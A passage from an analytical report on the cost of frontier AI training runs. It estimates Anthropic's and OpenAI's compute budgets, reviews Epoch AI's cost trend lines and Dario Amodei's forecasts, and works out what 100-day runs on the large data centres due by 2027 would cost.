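OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That figure covers all of its computing, including the cost of running ChatGPT.

The testimony implies that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on computing in 2025. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion in total that year, so computing would have been half of its spending. At Anthropic, computing was 58% of spending.

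An estimate based on the number of chips gives a similar sum. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that it had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s towards the end of the year. An average of 1.1 million, at $2 per chip per hour for a full year, would cost $19 billion.

The budget for 2026 may have been too low. In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* reported that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half. But cash burn is spending minus income, and it can't be used to work out how much of the extra money went on chips.

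### From Anthropic's total to a single run

Denain and Wu found that the share spent on final runs ranged from 9.6 to 22.6%. If that range applies to the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, all its final runs in those six months cost between $0.57 billion and $1.34 billion.

With the same three-month delay that Denain and Wu used, this money paid for models released between April and September. Anthropic released several in that time, among them Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If some of them share a pre-trained model, one large run accounts for much of the spending. The cost of the largest run then depends on how concentrated the spending was:

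| Largest run's part of all final-run spending | If final runs took 9.6% | If final runs took 22.6% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | $190 million | $450 million |
| Half | $285 million | $670 million |
| All of it | $570 million | $1.34 billion |

Most of these values fall in or near the $200 million to $500 million range usually given for 2026. At the lower share, a run of more than $500 million would have used almost 90% of the money for final runs, compared with less than 40% at the higher share.

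The accounts limit how much a run could plausibly have cost. A $3 billion run in the first half of 2026 would have taken half of what Anthropic spent on training, research and its own use of Claude, which is very hard to reconcile with how any of the three companies divided their spending. A $200 million run would be easily consistent with that division.

Research may have taken less than two thirds of the third quarter's $9.9 billion bill. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when customers want more than it has, so a larger part of the bill than in the first half may have gone on serving them. A two-thirds share would put research at about $6.6 billion for the quarter, more than its total for the whole first half.

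### Why the share may have changed

Anthropic's own models allow a rough test of the 10% figure for 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year, based on press reports from before the filing. Those reports implied total computing spending of $6.8 billion, 7% less than the filing later showed, so the research figure is probably close. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, both released in May 2025, cost about $280 million together, using the conversion from the previous section. That is 7% of $4.1 billion, before counting any models released later in the year. A share of about a tenth looks reasonable, though the compute estimates for both models are speculative.

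Final training runs' share of research compute spending had probably fallen by 2026. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final runs grew about 2.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that total compute spending grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If the cost of final runs kept growing 2.4-fold a year and research kept the same share of compute spending, a 9.6% share in 2024 would have fallen by 2026 to about 6% at OpenAI's growth rate and 3.5% at Anthropic's. At those shares, Anthropic's final runs in the first half of 2026 would have cost only $205 million to $365 million in total.

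The estimated cost of GPT-6 Astra supports the same conclusion. If OpenAI devotes two thirds of its $50 billion to research and internal use, as Anthropic does, that comes to about $33 billion. A tenth of that would pay for three to seven runs at Astra's estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. OpenAI called Astra its largest run so far, so it is unlikely to have made several more of that size in the same year. ChatGPT's users may well take up more than a third of OpenAI's computing, but even if research gets only $20 billion, a tenth would still pay for two to four such runs.

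The companies' own use of their models has also grown since 2024. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Growth that fast can't last long, and customer prices overstate what the computing costs OpenAI. Still, this work uses chip time, which Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic counts together with training. The companies' use of their own models was a minor expense in 2024, when OpenAI spent its $5 billion.

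Reinforcement learning could increase final runs' share of spending. In 2024 it added almost nothing to the cost of a final run. If a developer now spends as much on it as on pre-training, the final run costs twice as much as pre-training alone. But the experiments needed to design its practice tasks also add to research spending, so the share would rise only if spending on final runs grew faster than spending on experiments. No developer has published figures that show whether it did.

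The two Chinese companies can learn from others' experiments, so MiniMax's 22.6% is best treated as an upper limit for Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's 9.6% is a closer comparison for Anthropic. At that share, all of Anthropic's final runs in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $570 million together, so a single run above $500 million in those months is possible but unlikely.

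## The trend behind the forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2027

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They fitted a line to the estimated costs of past models and extended it.

### Fitting the line

The cost analysis started with 276 notable models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that had training compute estimates. It kept those that were among the ten largest by compute when released, which gave 41 amortised costs. An earlier version, which Epoch AI summarises on its website, had 45 models and found the same growth rate.

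The costs span several orders of magnitude, so the line is fitted to their logarithms:

log₁₀(cost) = a + b × release date in years

The estimated slope b is 0.38, so the cost grows by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year and doubles about every nine and a half months. The 90% interval for the annual growth factor is 2.0 to 2.9.

The fit has an R-squared of 0.58, so release dates account for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. If the models were spread evenly over the eight years, a typical one cost about six times more or less than the line predicts. The interval for the slope is much narrower because the deviations of 41 models partly cancel out, so the line is a decent guide to average growth even though it predicts the cost of individual models poorly.

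The study repeated the exercise with other data:

| Costs used | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised | 41 | 2.4 | 2.0–2.9 | 0.58 |
| Amortised, without TPU-trained models | 22 | 3.0 | 2.4–3.7 | 0.77 |
| Rental | 36 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.1 | 0.66 |

The difference between the growth rates for amortised and rental costs could be due to chance, while the effect of excluding models trained on Google's TPUs is too large for that. The TPU models have the least certain costs, and the remaining models fit their own trend line more closely. But excluding the TPU models removes almost half the sample, including Gemini Ultra, from a trend that is supposed to describe the frontier.

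The choice of models also affects the estimated growth rates. Purchase costs grew 2.5-fold a year across 40 models. But amortised costs grew 2.4-fold a year and training runs became about 1.2 times longer each year, which together would imply that purchase costs only doubled annually. Cottier and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the two analyses covering different models.

### From $40 million to a billion

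The forecast applies the growth rate to GPT-4, which had the highest amortised cost in the study:

cost = $40 million × 2.4^(years since March 2023)

At the central growth rate, the cost grows 28-fold in the 3.8 years between GPT-4's release and the start of 2027. It passes $1 billion in November 2026 and reaches $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. Growth of 2.0 times a year would give about $0.6 billion at that point, and 2.9 times would give $2.3 billion. By the end of 2027, the central figure is $2.7 billion and the range is $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion.

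That range reflects only the uncertainty in the growth rate. GPT-4's cost is also uncertain, with an error range of $12 million to $160 million. This alone would put the figure for the start of 2027 anywhere from $0.3 billion to $4.5 billion. Every doubling of the starting cost brings the billion-dollar date forward by nine and a half months.

Starting the projection from GPT-4 also means applying the growth rate for the ten largest models to the single most expensive one. That works only if the leader stays about as far ahead of the others as GPT-4 was in 2023. The formula gives a smooth curve, but the actual record rises only when somebody finishes a more expensive run. If a record is exactly on the curve and nobody beats it for a year, the curve will then be 2.4 times as high as the record.

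### Starting from other models

The next table repeats the calculation with different starting points and growth rates.

| Starting point | Growth per year | Reaches $1 billion | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, amortised, $40 million | 2.4 | November 2026 | $1.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| GPT-4, amortised, $40 million | 3.0 (no TPUs) | February 2026 | $2.6 billion | $7.8 billion |
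| GPT-4, rental, $78 million | 2.5 | December 2025 | $2.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Gemini Ultra, rental, $191 million | 2.5 | September 2025 | $3.2 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Grok 4, $490 million | 2.4 | May 2026 | $1.8 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Grok 4 by GPT-4's formula, $270–320 million | 2.4 | October 2026 to January 2027 | $1.0–1.2 billion | $2.4–2.8 billion |

Grok 4 is the natural model to restart the trend from, because it came out in July 2025, a year and a half after the study's data end. Starting from Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million, the trend reaches $1 billion around spring 2026 and a little over $4 billion by the end of 2027.

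Most of the half-year gap between this date and the original one comes from different ways of depreciating the chips. Under the formula used for GPT-4, Grok 4 cost only $270 million to $320 million. The original trend line, fitted to models released before 2024, gives $305 million for July 2025, which is very close to the cost of this later, record-breaking model. This is the best evidence for the forecast, but it is only one model, and outsiders had to estimate its chip-hours.

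GPT-6 Astra is a weaker test of the trend. Infobae estimated that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, cost $500 million to $1 billion. Infobae multiplied chip-hours by an hourly price, so its estimate is more fairly compared with the rental line, which had reached $1.9 billion by then, than with the GPT-4 line, which had reached about $860 million. GPT-4's rental cost was $63 million to $78 million, so Infobae's estimate implies growth of only 1.7 to 2.2 times a year.

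The rental line, at about $660 million, was also too high for Grok 4. The rows in the table that put the first billion-dollar run in 2025 or early 2026 therefore look too early, unless a developer made such a run and kept its cost secret. That is possible, since the companies most likely to have done it disclose the least.

### What a fitted line leaves open

Cottier and colleagues argue that growth in training costs is unlikely to stall in the next few years, and their evidence is eight years of exponential growth. They name electricity supply as one thing that could cause a stall. A regression on past costs can measure how fast they grew and how closely they followed a steady rate, but it can't show what would stop the growth, because nothing had stopped it in the years covered.

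Costs can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one new frontier model could in theory cost more than the output of the US economy around the mid-2030s. "At some point you will hit the limits," he told Meyer. Growth has to slow before then, but the regression can't be used to predict when. Extrapolating one or two years ahead is much safer than extrapolating ten, but the pause in compute growth after GPT-4 was long enough to affect even a short forecast.

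Epoch AI's own forecasters don't rely on the line alone. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, described a 2024 projection that reached $140 billion for the hardware behind the largest run in 2030 as "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". A year later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) set out three paths for the same quantity, which is a purchase cost:

| Path | Largest cluster in 2030 | Assumption |
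|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | Developers finish the clusters under construction, then stop scaling up, for example because progress disappoints |
| Median | $200 billion | Investment keeps growing about threefold a year, in line with past growth and recent revenue |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | Investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon, and construction goes faster than planned |

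The forecasters lowered their initial median and aggressive paths because the projected runs together would have needed an unreasonable amount of power in 2030. They also checked the paths against the personal guesses of 13 staff members.

On the median path, hardware value triples each year to reach $200 billion in 2030, so it is about $22 billion in 2028. By the amortisation formula, a 100-day run uses up roughly 9% of the value of new hardware, or $2 billion. That is close to the $2.7 billion from the GPT-4 line, but the two calculations share much of the same history, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one.

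### Epoch AI's newer growth rates

Later estimates from the same institute are mostly higher than 2.4 times a year. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to 2.8 times a year for the largest models. Sevilla estimated that costs were growing roughly threefold a year, reasoning that compute was growing fourfold while efficiency improved 1.3-fold.

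Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, gives the newest figure, which is higher still, at 3.5-fold growth in training costs a year. This fits the dashboard's other rates. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that costs grow about 3.4-fold a year.

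The fivefold rate covers only language models since 2020, while the 2.4-fold rate goes back to 2015 and includes large models of every kind, such as the game-playing AlphaZero. Cottier and colleagues cautioned that their trend might not hold for language models.

If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, a run at the end of 2027 would cost $11 billion, two and a half times as much as if they grow 2.4-fold a year.

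The record-holding models since GPT-4 don't support the higher rate. Grok 4 came out 2.3 years after GPT-4 and used 17 to 24 times as much compute, so compute grew 3.4- to 3.9-fold a year rather than fivefold. Cost grew 2.9-fold a year taking the two published estimates at face value, or 2.2- to 2.5-fold pricing both models by the same method. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4, rental cost rose from $4.3 million to $490 million, an average of 2.5-fold a year.

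So far, the lower rate has better matched growth in the cost of the single most expensive run, which is what this section is about. That comparison rests on only two record holders, too few to establish a trend. The dashboard's rate could also be right for leading models as a group, if the rest were catching up with the largest.

### An early forecast that started too low

Epoch AI had already extrapolated training costs in January 2023. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* started from Minerva, a Google model for mathematical problems released in mid-2022, which cost an estimated $3.27 million to train. The forecast assumed this cost would grow by 0.49 orders of magnitude, or 3.1-fold, a year and projected when a training run would cost 1% of US economic output.

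The same line gives about $100 million for July 2025. Grok 4 cost three to five times that, depending on the method, even though the assumed growth rate was above 2.4. The forecast was too low because the line started too low. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, five months before the forecast, for more than ten times Minerva's estimated cost, but outsiders didn't know. Any trend restarted in late 2026 could also start too low, because Grok 4 is only the largest run that Epoch AI has been able to identify.

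### Dario Amodei's billions

The best-known forecasts come from Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who projected that costs would rise about tenfold a year. Secondhand accounts differ on whether he meant the cost of a training run, a model or a cluster, so his original wording is worth checking.

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, asked what Anthropic would do once its rivals were making "$10 billion training runs" in two to three years. Amodei did not dispute the figure. He expected spending on the largest models to rise by a factor of roughly 100, but gave no date. Meyer quotes a more specific remark from the same month, that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model".

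The fullest forecast from 2023 appears in *Improving AI*, a published conversation (Amodei and Midha, 2023). Amodei estimated that the most expensive models then cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two. He thought several developers would probably have models "on the order of $1B" in 2024, and expected models costing several billion dollars, "perhaps even $10B", in 2025.

By April 2024 he had pushed his dates back slightly. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten* quotes him as saying that models then in training, due later that year or early the next, cost closer to $1 billion, and that models in 2025 and 2026 would cost closer to $5 billion or $10 billion. Cottier and colleagues cite this interview when they say that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

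Amodei's "model" can fairly be read as "run". In the same interview, he explained that the cost is essentially the number of chips multiplied by how long they run, since developers usually rent them by the hour. This is the rental cost of a training run, which differs from the price of a cluster and slightly from the amortised cost that Cottier and colleagues took him to mean.

The forecasts can now be compared with the estimates for the models that followed:

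| Forecast | For | Predicted cost | Most expensive known model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 | July 2025 | about $0.1 billion | Grok 4, $0.49 billion |
| Amodei, September 2023 | 2024 | about $1 billion, several developers | Llama 3.1 405B, $0.06–0.17 billion |
| Amodei, September 2023 | 2025 | several billion, perhaps $10 billion | Grok 3 or Grok 4, about $0.5 billion |
| Amodei, April 2024 | late 2024 or early 2025 | closer to $1 billion | Grok 3, $0.45–0.65 billion |
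| Amodei, April 2024 | 2025 and 2026 | $5 billion or $10 billion | GPT-6 Astra, $0.5–1 billion |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | start of 2027 | about $1 billion | GPT-6 Astra, $0.5–1 billion |

Amodei's forecasts were most accurate for models that were already in training when he spoke. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and probably cost around half a billion dollars or a little more, and GPT-4.5, released the same month, may have cost nearly as much. He overestimated by about a factor of two, which is a small error for this subject. His 2023 forecast of several billion-dollar models in 2024 was wrong if he meant models released that year. Epoch AI estimates that all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $480 million combined.

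Anthropic's own models cost less than he forecast. The company told Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on all its computing in 2025, which would not have covered a single $10 billion run.

Amodei's figures for 2025 as a whole were about ten to twenty times the cost of the largest known run. The lower end of his forecast for 2026 also looks far too high. At $3.50 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips would have to run for more than a year and a half to cost $5 billion. OpenAI could afford that on its $50 billion computing budget, but it has said nothing about Astra that suggests a run that long.

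His forecasts are much more accurate as predictions of what clusters cost. Grok 4's 100,000 H100s would have cost $5 billion to $6 billion to buy with servers and network, at the prices used earlier for Llama 3.1. The data centre capacity for Astra's 100,000 newer chips would cost roughly $9 billion to $11 billion, at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt. These amounts are close to what he predicted for 2025 and 2026, but his April 2024 forecasts were not about the cost of clusters.

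His later remarks are harder to interpret. ITPro reports that in 2024 he expected training costs to reach $10 billion and then $100 billion over "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". Later that year, Data Center Dynamics quotes him as saying that most frontier companies were operating at a scale of roughly $1 billion, would go to a few billion in 2025 and might pass $10 billion in 2026. For 2027, he explicitly described an ambition to build $100 billion clusters. If the earlier amounts in that answer were also cluster prices, they were about right. If they were the costs of single runs, they were again roughly ten times too high. At a later Council on Foreign Relations event, he again talked of models that cost $10 billion "to train", so he had still not settled on one meaning.

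## What a run on the data centres announced for 2027 would cost

A forecast can also start from planned data centres instead of past costs. Companies seldom say how many chips a data centre will hold, but they announce its power capacity, and local authorities publish permits for its generators. An outsider can use the power capacity to estimate the number of chips, then the chip-hours in a training run, and then the run's cost in dollars and its compute in FLOP.

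Epoch AI has estimated the power and computing capacity of 99 sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. The example below is Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. In its 2026 summary, Epoch AI called it the largest known AI data centre, with roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.1 gigawatts of power and a capital cost of $35 billion. The site has grown since, but another is now larger.

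### From a site's power to its chips

Less than half of a site's power reaches the AI chips. For a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 servers, Epoch AI calculates the site's power from that of the chips using three factors. A server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips. Network switches and other shared machines raise the total for computing equipment, or IT power, to 1.14 times the power of the servers. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses then raise the site's peak power to 1.4 times IT power. Multiplying these factors gives 2.44, so the chips get 41% of the site's peak power.

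A data centre's headline power figure can refer to the whole site or to IT power alone. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each building has 103 megawatts of IT power, but Epoch AI puts each building's total power at 147 megawatts, about 40% more.

New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts is the total for the site. For large cloud companies such as Amazon, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that total power is only 1.2 times IT power, which leaves about 910 megawatts. This matches the March 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The next step is to divide by the power per chip:

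number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

Amazon fills the site with its own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that each chip needs 871 watts, including its share of the server and network, so 910 megawatts can run about 1.04 million of them. A Trainium2 has 66% of an H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so together the chips are equivalent to 686,000 H100s.

The power estimate is the first source of uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It usually works from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, which can lead to large errors. When it mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

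Amazon's buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so Epoch AI can't use this method at New Carlisle. Instead, it uses a building's roof, its generators and how long earlier buildings took to judge whether the building is running. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate of 457,000 for the buildings then open.

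The type of chip matters as much as the power. If the 910 megawatts at New Carlisle supplied Nvidia GB200 servers instead of Amazon's chips, the site would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 60% more. The chips there are well known, but at many other sites Epoch AI has to infer the type from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

### The whole of New Carlisle for 100 days

Running about 700,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days would take 1.68 billion H100-equivalent-hours. At $2 per hour, the run would cost about $3.4 billion.

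At 40% utilisation of the H100's 16-bit peak, the run would perform 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and 110 times the leaked figure for GPT-4.

If the power estimate alone were off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the cost could be anywhere from $2.4 billion to $4.7 billion. The price per H100-equivalent-hour is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 in 2024, before the rise in chip rents described earlier.

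A 2026 rental deal offers a rough check on the rate of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. At $2 an hour, that sum would rent 856,000 H100-equivalents for a year. To get that rate, Anthropic would need about 550,000 of them from Colossus 2, half of what was running there in June. If it gets fewer, it is paying more than $2 an hour, and the premium may be large, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

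The FLOP figure depends on utilisation and the number format. Utilisation of 30 to 50% would give 1.8 to 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These percentages come from runs on tens of thousands of chips, and keeping a million chips busy on one model may be harder. But Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed. Grok 4's figures imply utilisation of 28% of the 8-bit peak, and at that rate the same 100 days would yield 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

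Chips also stand idle at times. Epoch AI says that AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. A single large run might keep the site busier, but some of the million chips would always be out of service. The cost would still be $3.4 billion, since a customer who rents the whole site pays for the idle hours too.

### What the same 100 days cost the owner

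In Epoch AI's cost model, described earlier, a site with one gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of the upfront cost, and the building, land and electrical works account for the other $12 billion.

To turn the purchase into a yearly cost, Epoch AI charges 13% of the price of the facility, alongside the 24% for servers and networking used earlier:

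yearly cost = 0.24 × $26 billion + 0.13 × $12 billion + $0.9 billion = $8.7 billion

Epoch AI's own total is $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, which differs from the total here because Epoch AI treats land separately and the inputs here are rounded. At Epoch AI's rate, New Carlisle's 910 megawatts would cost $7.7 billion a year, or $2.1 billion for 100 days. The 100 days would cost about $1.7 billion if the computing equipment lasted seven years, and about $3.2 billion if it lasted three.

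The amortised method that Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4 gives nearly the same answer. If the hardware were new, depreciation and electricity would cost the owner $2.2 billion, a little under two thirds of the $3.4 billion that an outside customer would pay at $2 an hour.

As in the earlier estimates, electricity hardly affects the result. Running the equipment at full capacity for 100 days, rather than at the 71% assumed in the model, would add less than $70 million.

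Other sources broadly support the cost per gigawatt. An Investing.com article, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, summarises a breakdown by the research firm Bernstein in which mechanical and electrical systems account for nearly a third of the total. The dollar amounts in the breakdown imply a little over $30 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's figure is also about $30 billion if the gigawatt includes cooling and losses.

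Sites that generate their own electricity cost more. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an empty building with power and cooling usually costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. The head of Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, put his company's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants. Using that figure instead of the $12 billion in Epoch AI's model brings the site's total cost to $45 billion per gigawatt, but raises the yearly cost by only about 11%, because buildings and power plants last much longer than chips.

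### How newer chips change the price

A billion dollars at $2 per H100-equivalent-hour pays for 208,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That number of chips is less than a third of New Carlisle's capacity at the size given in Epoch AI's summary. Each of the eight buildings at Abilene holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents, so the run would need fewer than two of them.

But the $2 rate fits older chips better than new ones. A Blackwell GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so $2 per H100-equivalent hour would mean $5.06 per chip-hour. Infobae assumed $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour when it estimated the cost of GPT-6 Astra, or $1.00 to $1.40 per H100-equivalent hour. At those prices, a billion-dollar run lasting 100 days needs 300,000 to 420,000 H100-equivalents, or about 120,000 to 170,000 Blackwell chips.

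The owner's cost falls for the same reason. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI hardware per watt has barely changed, so it applies $38 billion per gigawatt to every site. If a new generation of chips does twice as many operations per watt, each operation costs half as much. The table shows the effect at $8.5 million per megawatt a year. The last row uses the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI projects for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana.

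| Chips | H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power | Owner's cost per H100-equivalent-hour | H100-equivalents that $1 billion pays for over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 690 | $1.41 | 300,000 |
| Trainium2 | 750 | $1.29 | 320,000 |
| Blackwell GB200 | 1,210 | $0.80 | 520,000 |
| Projected for Hyperion | 2,540 | $0.38 | 1.1 million |

A billion dollars at the owner's cost therefore pays for 100 days on about 430 megawatts, whichever chips are used. The amount of computing does depend on the chips, and is more than three times as large in the last row as in the first. For a late-2027 run, it is therefore better to estimate the cost from the power and the FLOP from the number of H100-equivalents.

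The constant price per watt is a simplification. Amazon makes Trainium2 for its own use and doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on it, so New Carlisle may have cost less than $38 billion per gigawatt. The gain in the last row is also based on 8-bit speed. If a new chip improves less with 16-bit numbers, a developer who trains in that format will save less than the table shows.

### The largest sites due by the end of 2027

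The table lists the sites most often mentioned for the next large training runs, with Epoch AI's estimates of their IT power and their computing capacity in millions of H100-equivalents. The middle column shows what should be running on 31 December 2027.

| Site and owner of the chips | Late 2026 | End of 2027 | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 1,246 MW, 1.48 million | 1,531 MW, 1.82 million (from February) | none listed |
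| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW, 0.82 million | unchanged | 1,925 MW, 1.75 million (March 2028) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW, 1.02 million | unchanged | none, complete |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW, 0.77 million | 868 MW, 0.99 million (from July) | 1,022 MW, 1.16 million (July 2028) |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 MW, 0.77 million | unchanged | none, complete |
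| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 369 MW, 0.45 million | 737 MW, 0.89 million (from February) | 2,263 MW, 4.53 million (May 2028) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | none | none | 1,632 MW, 4.14 million (January 2028) |

Colossus 2 became the largest site by power in November 2026. Early that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed it at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. Colossus 2 should remain the largest of the seven sites until Hyperion opens.

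The biggest increases in capacity come just too late for 2027. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the first phase will start on 1 January 2028, and the large second stages at New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin follow that spring. To host a 100-day run that finishes in 2027, a site must be ready by about 22 September.

That date also rules out several sites that are not in the table. In a chart from June 2026, Epoch AI expected Google's Goodnight site to reach 2 million H100-equivalents on 1 October 2027 and a site at Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million in mid-November. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* has since cut the projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.25 million, after the chips expected there changed.

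There is also no time to start another site from scratch. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to build. Any site big enough for a record run in 2027 should already be visible from above, though Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

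The next table gives the cost of a 100-day run using the whole of each site. It uses each site's size at the end of 2027, except for Hyperion, where it uses the size in early 2028. The FLOP figures assume 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

| Site | Owner's cost | Rental at $2 | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | $3.6 billion | $8.8 billion | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |
| New Carlisle | $2.4 billion | $3.9 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
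| Prometheus | $2.0 billion | $4.7 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Stargate Abilene | $1.9 billion | $4.9 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | $1.7 billion | $4.3 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Fairwater Atlanta | $1.5 billion | $3.7 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Hyperion (2028) | $3.8 billion | $19.9 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |

A run at any of these sites could reach a billion dollars, even when priced at the owner's cost. The figures in the rental column are too high for every site except New Carlisle, because the others have or will have newer chips, and the Hyperion figure is unrealistically high. At $1 per H100-equivalent-hour, close to the bottom of Infobae's range, 100 days on all of Colossus 2 would cost $4.4 billion. These amounts are ceilings for a run of that length at one site, since the owners also need the chips for other work.

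Known construction also falls short of the recent trend. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for power. If capacity kept doubling every seven months from Colossus 2's size in late November 2026, the largest site would have more than 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. No site in the database is due to have half of that before Hyperion opens.

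### How reliable the dates have been

Owners' announcements have often been too optimistic. In September 2025, Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cited a SemiAnalysis report that xAI had secured the power to deploy more than a gigawatt at Colossus 2 within the quarter. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* quoted a post of 17 January 2026 in which Elon Musk announced that the site was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April.

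The site had only 239 megawatts of IT power when Musk posted, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. It reached 490 megawatts in April and 946 in June, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 gigawatts in February 2027, ten months later than Musk said. Even so, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has built faster than anyone else in the table. The site went from cleared land to almost a gigawatt in under 16 months.

OpenAI's site at Abilene started just as quickly. Crusoe finished the first two buildings about a year after construction began, the fastest Cleanview had measured. It planned to finish the third and fourth in March 2026, but Cleanview wrote in June that they were still not online. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that they opened in late May, so the delay was about two months or a little longer.

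Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI infers from the pace of construction that the last two opened in early November, but Oracle gave no date for them.

The chips in a finished data centre don't always run. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that problems with power and cooling took the Abilene site offline for days at a time during its first winter. OpenAI had also planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* says that the company dropped the plan in favour of other locations, and Microsoft took over the neighbouring 900-megawatt site.

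The next Stargate site, 20 kilometres away in Shackelford County, is unlikely to make up the difference in 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that it will have 1,400 megawatts of IT power and 3.6 million H100-equivalents, at a cost of $53 billion. Nothing was running there in July 2026, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the site to be complete until the last quarter of 2028. In New Mexico, the state land office blocked a gas pipeline for another Stargate site in March 2026.

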